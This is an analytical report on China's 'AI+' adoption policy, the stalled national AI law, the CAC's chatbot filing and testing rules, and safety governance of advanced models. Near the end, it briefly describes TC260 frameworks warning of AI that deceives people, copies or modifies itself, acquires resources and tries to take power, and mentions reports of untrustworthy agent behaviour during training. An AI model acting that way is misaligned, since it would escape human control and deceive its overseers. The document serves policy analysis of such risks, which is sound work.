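Law and safety come last among the supports. Paragraph 13 deals mostly with investment and public funding, but near its end the State Council asks for better AI laws, regulations and ethical codes, and for officials to "advance legislative work related to the healthy development of AI". It does not promise a general AI law or set a deadline. The State Council also wants to "optimize" security assessments and the filing system for AI services. That could mean stricter or lighter checks, but lighter ones seem more likely because the document is about faster adoption.

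In paragraph 14, the State Council names three sources of risk: models whose workings people cannot inspect, hallucinations (false model output presented as fact) and algorithmic bias. It asks for risks to be assessed in advance and for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. Regulators are to classify AI uses by type and level of risk, and industry is to partly regulate itself.

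These are reasonable aims, but the State Council gave no agency the job of carrying them out and did not define an emergency. In 2017 it had asked for safety certification and a shared testing platform, but the 2025 passage on model evaluation is about making models more capable. Elsewhere in the opinions, the State Council encouraged AI that offers emotional comfort and companionship, but did not name emotional dependence as a risk.

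Progress on paragraph 14 seems to have been slow. On 9 October 2026 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council again called for systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. They did so in opinions on "new quality productive forces", their term for growth based on advanced technology.

### From the NDRC to the factory

The State Council told the NDRC to coordinate AI+ and left ministries and local governments to adapt it to their own conditions. Within weeks, the NDRC and the National Energy Administration issued the first sector plan, for energy, which relied heavily on better sharing of energy data.

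The manufacturing plan, MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), has wider backing. Its eight issuing bodies include the NDRC, the CAC, the education ministry and the agency that oversees central state-owned companies. They completed it on 25 December 2025, and MIIT posted it on 7 January 2026. In CSET's English translation, they commit to selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises, building a world-leading open-source ecosystem and strengthening safety and security governance. Unlike the 70 percent target, the 1,000-enterprise target is easy to check, but officials can meet it by choosing companies that already use AI well, much as MOST chose strong cities for its pilot zones.

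Counts of smart factories also need care. At its briefing on 3 November 2026, the NDRC reported more than 56,000, according to CCTV's *我国人工智能发展速度及应用规模全球领先* (2026). Two weeks earlier, according to 东方财富网's *国家统计局：规模以上制造业人工智能技术重点场景应用普及率超过了1/3* (2026), the statistics bureau had given the same number for basic-grade factories alone, plus just over 9,000 advanced-grade and 500 "excellent"-grade factories. Economic Daily's figure for AI use, more than 70 percent of business tasks, covers only a small top group of "leading" factories.

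More than 30 national pilot bases let companies test AI applications before wider use. The company Inspur Yunzhou is building one in Jinan for industrial software, with 20 demonstration projects. In education, the State Council wants AI study companions and virtual teachers, though the economist Zhu Keli told Xinhua that schools should not rush to follow the trend.

The opinions promise fiscal support, long-term capital and government purchases, but don't specify an amount. The largest figure comes from a Bloomberg report, cited by Arcesati, that the government planned up to 500 billion yuan in additional semiconductor subsidies. These would support the domestic supply of computing power, not its use in factories or clinics.

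The outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, the national development plan for 2026–2030, also calls for the full implementation of AI+, according to People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026). Inclusion in a five-year plan makes a policy harder for a ministry to drop quietly when attention shifts. Before the legislature adopted the plan, Arcesati expected it to put AI into traditional industries such as mining and chemicals, expand the use of AI in science and reduce dependence on foreign chips.

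On 16 October 2026 Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council executive meeting that heard a progress report on AI+. National Business Daily's *再提“人工智能+”！国务院最新部署* (2026) reports that ministers wanted practical use to drive innovation, with more pilot testing, better data and closer planning of computing and electricity. On safety, they called for different treatment by industry and level of risk, stronger risk assessment, and a firm safety "bottom line". The article does not give an adoption rate to compare with the 70 percent target or identify who would decide when a system had crossed the bottom line.

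The economist Pan Helin told the newspaper he wanted mandatory tests before release in medicine, finance, energy and government, a human with the final say in high-risk cases, and lighter rules for office software and entertainment. The meeting did not adopt his proposals.

On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's high-tech department, said that work would start with dangerous or exhausting jobs in mines, at heights and in disaster relief. The NDRC would also write more detailed plans for key industries and a guide to classifying AI applications, according to *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系* (Yicai, 2026). If the guide gives ministries common categories to count, it could make the adoption figures easier to compare.

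### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The sixth field, global cooperation, produced a new institution within a year. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries including China signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the other signatories. The members committed to beneficial, safe and fair AI and chose Shanghai as the headquarters.

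Xi Jinping presented WAICO the next day as an answer to the Global South, a common term for developing countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called it a "natural development" of the AI governance initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His support matters because the State Council had named the UN as the main channel for governing AI in the AI+ opinions. WAICO's members promise to uphold the UN Charter, but the organization is independent of the UN.

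WAICO had 38 founding members by 3 November, but China was still working to bring it into operation, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University, told the newspaper that lasting results would require practical cooperation as well as agreement on principles. He expects WAICO to help countries with limited AI capabilities through training and technical work. Members could provide this help without agreeing on safety limits for the most advanced models.

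### Whether AI+ will work

In September 2025, Singer and Sheehan both doubted that AI+ would have the same effect as Internet+, the policy it was modeled on. Local governments and investors had plenty of money in the 2010s, and Singer counts an average of 238 new venture funds a year. By 2025, land sales had fallen, local governments had large debts and venture capital was scarce. Sheehan reports that investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about 25 billion dollars in 2021 to 8.6 billion in 2024.

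They also argued that AI is harder to adopt than the internet services of the 2010s. A restaurant could join a delivery platform with little effort, but a hospital may need months or years to fit an AI system to its medical work, existing software and legal obligations.

Sheehan also set out the optimistic case. The richest cities still have money and can work out the problems before others follow. China has a vast manufacturing base, with robot makers close to the factories that would buy their machines. The opinions also give officials some political cover if an experiment fails. Sheehan watched Internet+ at first hand and believes it sped up the growth of new companies and services. He disagrees with Jeffrey Ding's view that China is generally poor at spreading technology, but he leaned towards the pessimistic case in 2025.

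Investment in 2026 has weakened the argument about venture capital. CNNIC counted 1,255 AI investment deals in the first half of the year, worth about 250 billion yuan (roughly 37 billion dollars), or 182 percent of the total for all of 2025. CNNIC evidently counts more broadly than Sheehan's source, but even half its figure would be about twice what Sheehan reports for the whole of 2024. The average deal also grew, from about 85 million yuan in 2025 to about 200 million, so much of the money may have gone to a few model and robot makers, and less to the specialised firms that would fit AI into a factory or hospital.

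The argument about installation has held up much better. Nine months after MIIT's figure for the end of 2025, the official share of larger manufacturers using AI was still "over 30 percent". The rounding could hide some growth, but there is no sign of a surge towards 70 percent. Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's Development Research Center, told China Daily that the main obstacles in manufacturing were strict demands on data and reliability, the variety of production settings, and cost, rather than the models. If he is right, cheap open models solve only the easier part of the problem.

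The effect of local debt is harder to judge. Chongqing's targets show that local governments still want to compete, but setting a target doesn't require spending any money. Economic Daily reports that companies, especially smaller ones, also hesitate to invest because the returns are uncertain.

Even wide adoption of AI might not raise productivity much. Arcesati would judge success by output per worker in each industry, since a count of robots does not show whether they save labour. The official figures on users, factories and datasets do not measure output per worker. Yang expects AI's short-term contribution to growth to depend on investment in computing infrastructure, so GDP could rise while factories gain little from using AI.

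Sheehan also warned against giving the policy too much credit if AI does spread. An economic recovery, easier technology or the persistence of Chinese entrepreneurs could explain the spread just as well. In his experience, such documents have most of their effect in the first two years or so. AI+ reaches the two-year mark in August 2027.

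## The AI law on the legislative agenda and the safety rules made without it

The 2017 plan called for China's first AI laws by 2025. A general AI law reached the State Council's agenda in 2023 but dropped off its list of bills in 2025. It returned in 2026 as a promise, without a bill. Meanwhile the CAC, the internet regulator, wrote most of the rules that Chinese AI companies must follow.

### Four years of work plans

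The State Council's yearly legislative work plan sorts bills into two groups. Bills in the first group are due to go to the NPC Standing Committee, and each has a named drafter. Those in the second are only in preparation and have no named drafters. The State Council (2023) put 17 bills in the first group of its plan issued on 6 June 2023. The AI law was in the second, 25th of 34 in the plan's annex. Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) linked the listing to the spread of ChatGPT and to the aim of regulating AI-generated content while promoting innovation. A bill in the second group may not advance soon; a telecommunications law was there in 2023 and was still there in 2026.

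The State Council's legislative plan of 9 May 2024 had 21 bills in its first group (Wininger, 2024, *China's State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan*). The AI law was again only in preparation (Geopolitechs, 2024). *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law*, by the law firm Akin Gump (2024), overstated the law's status by saying that the State Council would submit the draft that year. The NPC Standing Committee's 2024 plan was more cautious still, calling for research on the "healthy development of artificial intelligence" without naming a bill (NPC Observer, 2024).

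The science ministry, MOST, was leading the drafting of the AI law and had a "framework draft", according to a committee report to the legislature cited by Changhao (2025) in *February 2025*. A year later, Changhao (2026), in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, found no meaningful news of the law in the committees' reports.

By then the State Council had taken the law off its list. Xinhua's *China's State Council outlines legislative priorities for 2025* (2025) reported the new plan on 14 May 2025. Its annex has 16 bills in the first group and 25 in the second, and none is about AI. In the text of the plan, the State Council promised only to "promote the legislative work for AI development", as translated by Phoebe Zhang in the SCMP article *What do China's plans for 'comprehensive' new AI law mean for future*. In its own 2025 plan, the NPC Standing Committee kept AI among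 its preparatory projects, told "relevant parties" to hurry their research and drafting, and set no date for a review.

"Legislative work" can end in an amendment to another law, as it did in 2025. The Standing Committee's plan also scheduled a first review of changes to the Cybersecurity Law, and those changes included China's first general statutory article on AI.

The plan of 11 May 2026 is the most ambitious in tone. In its preface, translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), the State Council promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence". It also promised better laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Zhang called this the first confirmation that China was drawing up a comprehensive law. But none of the plan's 42 bills, 14 for submission and 28 in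 preparation, is an AI law. A final item, for projects that the Party's Central Committee or the State Council may assign later, leaves room to add one. The Standing Committee included AI in its plan for a third year, with the same open-ended wording as in 2025.

Officials have since repeated the promise. In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, spoke only of faster research on AI legislation. On 31 July the NDRC, the economic planning ministry, promised to speed up the "AI Law" by name, according to the headline of IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On 2 November, 新京报's *司法部杨向斌：数字时代下应推进人工智能相关立法* (2026) reported a similar call from a justice ministry official, Yang Xiangbin. A day later the NDRC's Wang Ruomeng promised faster "foundational and comprehensive" legislation, along with safety standards covering an AI system's whole life cycle. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted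 on 4 November that China still had no dedicated national AI law.

None of these officials gave a date. Bills usually go through three readings at meetings roughly two months apart, so even one submitted that week would have been unlikely to pass before the spring of 2027.

### Reasons for the delay and the new push

Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, gives the fullest defence of waiting in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026). Zhi argues that China should write narrow rules first and a general law once legislators understand the technology, its uses and the existing rules well enough. AI in a hospital and AI in a car raise different problems, and a law that covered both might contain little beyond principles. Zhi also argues that narrow rules are quicker, and that legislators can learn what works from court cases and local laws.

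This argument is reasonable, but it would justify waiting almost indefinitely, since the technology keeps changing. Economic priorities probably played a part too, though no official has given them as the reason. The bill disappeared from the State Council's list four months after DeepSeek released R1, when officials were warming to AI companies.

One argument for legislating now is that the requirements for filing, transparency and safety assessment rest on departmental rules. Zhi wants to move them into higher-level law in due course, to give them more authority and improve enforcement. He also wants clear rules on training data, intellectual property, and how liability is divided among developers, providers and users. People in the industry told Zhang that the government had gained enough practical experience to move faster.

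Local governments have added to the pressure. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI laws in 2022. By October 2026, Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had drafts at first review, and Guangzhou's was close to a third review, according to *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state-run news weekly 瞭望. Guangdong province and Hangzhou had put drafts out for comment. The local drafts can serve as trials for a national law, but experts told the magazine that liability, citizens' rights and supervision across regions need national legislation.

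### What a licence might cover

Scholars have published their own drafts of an AI law. These are not official texts and do not show what MOST's framework draft contains. The first came from a Chinese Academy of Social Sciences project in August 2023, and DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) provides an English translation. A second version followed in April 2024. A separate group from seven law schools published its draft in March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024).

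The two groups differ on licensing. The Academy's project proposed a "negative list" of AI products and services. A company would need a licence for anything on the list and would only have to register the rest. Akin Gump describes this as a way to avoid excessive compliance costs. The law schools instead proposed extra duties for "critical AI", which includes AI in critical infrastructure and very large general-purpose models. Their draft relies mainly on risk assessment and incident reporting and does not appear to require a comparable licence.

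What the negative list covered would depend largely on who wrote it. A regulator could list models for dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. It could also list only sensitive uses, such as medicine and news, in which case a dangerous general-purpose model might not need a licence.

### The rules in force

The Cybersecurity Law now has one article on AI. On 23 October 2025 Wang Xiang, a spokesman for the legislature's legal affairs commission, described the proposed article as a statement of principle, according to 央视新闻's *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025). Under it, the state would support research, algorithms and infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. China Daily's *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (2025) reported that the aim was to balance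 development and security. The Standing Committee adopted the amendment on 28 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

Zhi sees the article as a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI. In practice, ministries can cite it as the legal basis for new rules, but the article itself does not require developers to test anything.

The detailed duties come from elsewhere, and only some of them began with the State Council.

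| Rule | Issued by | Date | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | CAC and three other bodies | in force March 2022 | a Party Central Committee programme of 2020 |
| Provisions on "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and similar content) | CAC and two ministries | in force January 2023 | the same Party programme |
| Interim measures on generative AI | CAC and six other bodies | in force August 2023 | the CAC, after ChatGPT |
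| Network data regulations, with an article on AI training data | State Council | in force January 2025 | the State Council's work plans; the CAC organised the drafting |
| Measures on labelling AI content | CAC and three other bodies | in force September 2025 | the CAC, building on its deep synthesis rules |
| Trial measures on AI ethics review | MIIT and nine other bodies | issued April 2026 | joint Party and State Council opinions on research ethics, 2022 |

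The State Council's influence is clearest in data and ethics. The rules that most affect chatbots came through the CAC, which is also a Party office, and grew out of its older work policing online content. The 2017 plan called for AI regulations in general terms but did not include an algorithm registry or labels on generated text.

### A chatbot on its way to the public

If a company in Hangzhou develops a chatbot, the generative AI measures apply once the company offers the service to the public in mainland China, not while its staff are building the model and using it internally.

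If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. In practice, this requirement covers nearly every public chatbot. The assessment follows a standard from TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators use it when reviewing filings.

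The February 2024 version of the standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group concerns "core socialist values" and includes subversion, separatism and damage to the national image. The other four cover discrimination, commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, harm to individual rights, and inaccurate or unreliable output in sensitive services such as medical information.

The company first checks its training data and may not use any source in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful. It then writes at least 2,000 test questions covering the 31 risks and tests the chatbot on a sample of at least 1,000. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. A second set contains questions the chatbot should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of them. A third set contains questions it should answer, many of them about Chinese politics,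 history and culture. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of these, so the company can't pass by making the chatbot refuse every political question.

Next, the company sends its results and other documents to the provincial cyberspace office, which reviews them and forwards them to the CAC in Beijing. Officials can test the model themselves. If they accept the filing, the company receives a number to display to users. A business that builds its product on another company's filed model can usually complete a simpler registration with the local office.

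Since September 2025 the company has also had to label the chatbot's output. Users must see a notice in or beside the text. Files that users download or export must also carry a hidden metadata label identifying the provider, and social media platforms check for it when someone uploads the file. After launch, the company has to stop illegal output, correct the model and report the problem to the authorities. The CAC can order the company to suspend the service.

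China checks ordinary chatbots before release, which few other countries do. The checks mainly test whether a model's answers are acceptable, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

### Severe risks from advanced models

The first AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, a Chinese standards body, came out in September 2024 and covers both misuse and loss of control. It warns that AI could help with cyberattacks and make it easier for non-experts to design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it recommends that developers keep sensitive information on these weapons out of their training data. It also describes future systems that acquire resources on their own, copy themselves and try to take power from humans.

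The second version, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. It recommends that people be able to cut a system off in extreme cases, and that regulators grade AI by its use, its level of intelligence and the scale of its deployment. Both versions are guidance, so developers face no penalty for ignoring them.

In its 2024 chatbot standard, TC260 also told developers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the use of AI in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. It attached no test questions or pass marks to this advice, though it had set both for political content.

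The State Council has moved towards similar language. At its executive meeting on 29 June 2026, it called for rules on ethics, testing and certification, and for a "dynamically adaptive" system of safety supervision, graded by type and level of risk. According to Xinhua's *国务院常务会议部署人工智能发展有关工作* (2026), it also asked for faster work on very large computing clusters and wider commercial use of AI. The 2017 plan had already included testing and certification, so the State Council was partly repeating a nine-year-old instruction.

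The Party and State Council opinions of 9 October 2026 rank higher but are narrower on safety. The AI passage, reproduced in Yicai's *中共中央、国务院：全面实施“人工智能+”行动* (2026), is mostly about adoption. Its last sentence repeats the call in the AI+ opinions for monitoring, warning and emergency response. The passage omits graded supervision, which the State Council returned to a week later.

The NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, had made the same call on 31 July 2026. The repetition shows that the idea has top-level support, and suggests that the system was still unfinished. Neither instruction from 2026 put a particular agency in charge of it.

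No known binding rule in China requires developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a biological attack or escaping human control, before training, using or releasing it. The ethics review measures of April 2026 could lead to such tests if review committees asked for them. Some Chinese developers test voluntarily. In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, whose head briefed the cabinet in February 2026, and the safety group Concordia AI published a framework that sets "red lines" for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control.

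### Are the safety instructions taking hold?

Those who think so can point to the past year's rules. Yicai's *深化拓展“人工智能+”，国常会最新部署* (2026) describes the ethics review measures as China's first rules specifically on that subject, replacing general principles with set procedures and supervision. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued opinions on AI agents, making safety and reliability a minimum condition for the industry.

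The local drafts are better evidence because they turn graded supervision into duties. Shenzhen and Shanghai already require an advance assessment for high-risk uses and lighter checks for the rest, and the new drafts keep this model, according to 瞭望. Under Jiangsu's draft, providers would have to explain decisions to the people affected in fields such as health care, finance and justice. Nanjing and Hangzhou would let companies try out uncertain technologies within set limits. The magazine connected the push for AI that people can understand and predict with recent reports of untrustworthy behaviour by agents during training, so at least some of the discussion includes worries about control.

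The opposing view is that content control and growth come first. CSET, in the introduction to its translation of the State Council's AI+ opinions, describes them as encouraging faster adoption across virtually every industry. Every local AI law in the current round is a "promotion" law. Legal Daily mentioned encouraging innovation in its headline, and Zhi's first advice to legislators was to remove obstacles to AI development. Zhi also wants strict protection for personal data and against algorithmic discrimination, but his priorities for the next three to five years do not include tests for catastrophic misuse.

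For now, the second view fits the binding rules better. The CAC can keep a chatbot off the market over its political answers, and it has detailed pass marks for judging them. Nothing comparable exists for weapons or loss of control. The first view has more support in what officials have started to build since 2025, and a general AI law could still change which view fits better.

Graded supervision may not be enough even if every ministry adopts it. The local drafts grade AI mainly by the risk of its use, which suits a diagnostic tool or a hiring system. But a model that can find software flaws or guide a biology experiment has that ability whatever it is used for. China's leading developers also publish models for anyone to download, after which regulators can no longer control who uses them or for what. Testing for such abilities would have to happen before release, and the State Council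 has not yet ordered it.
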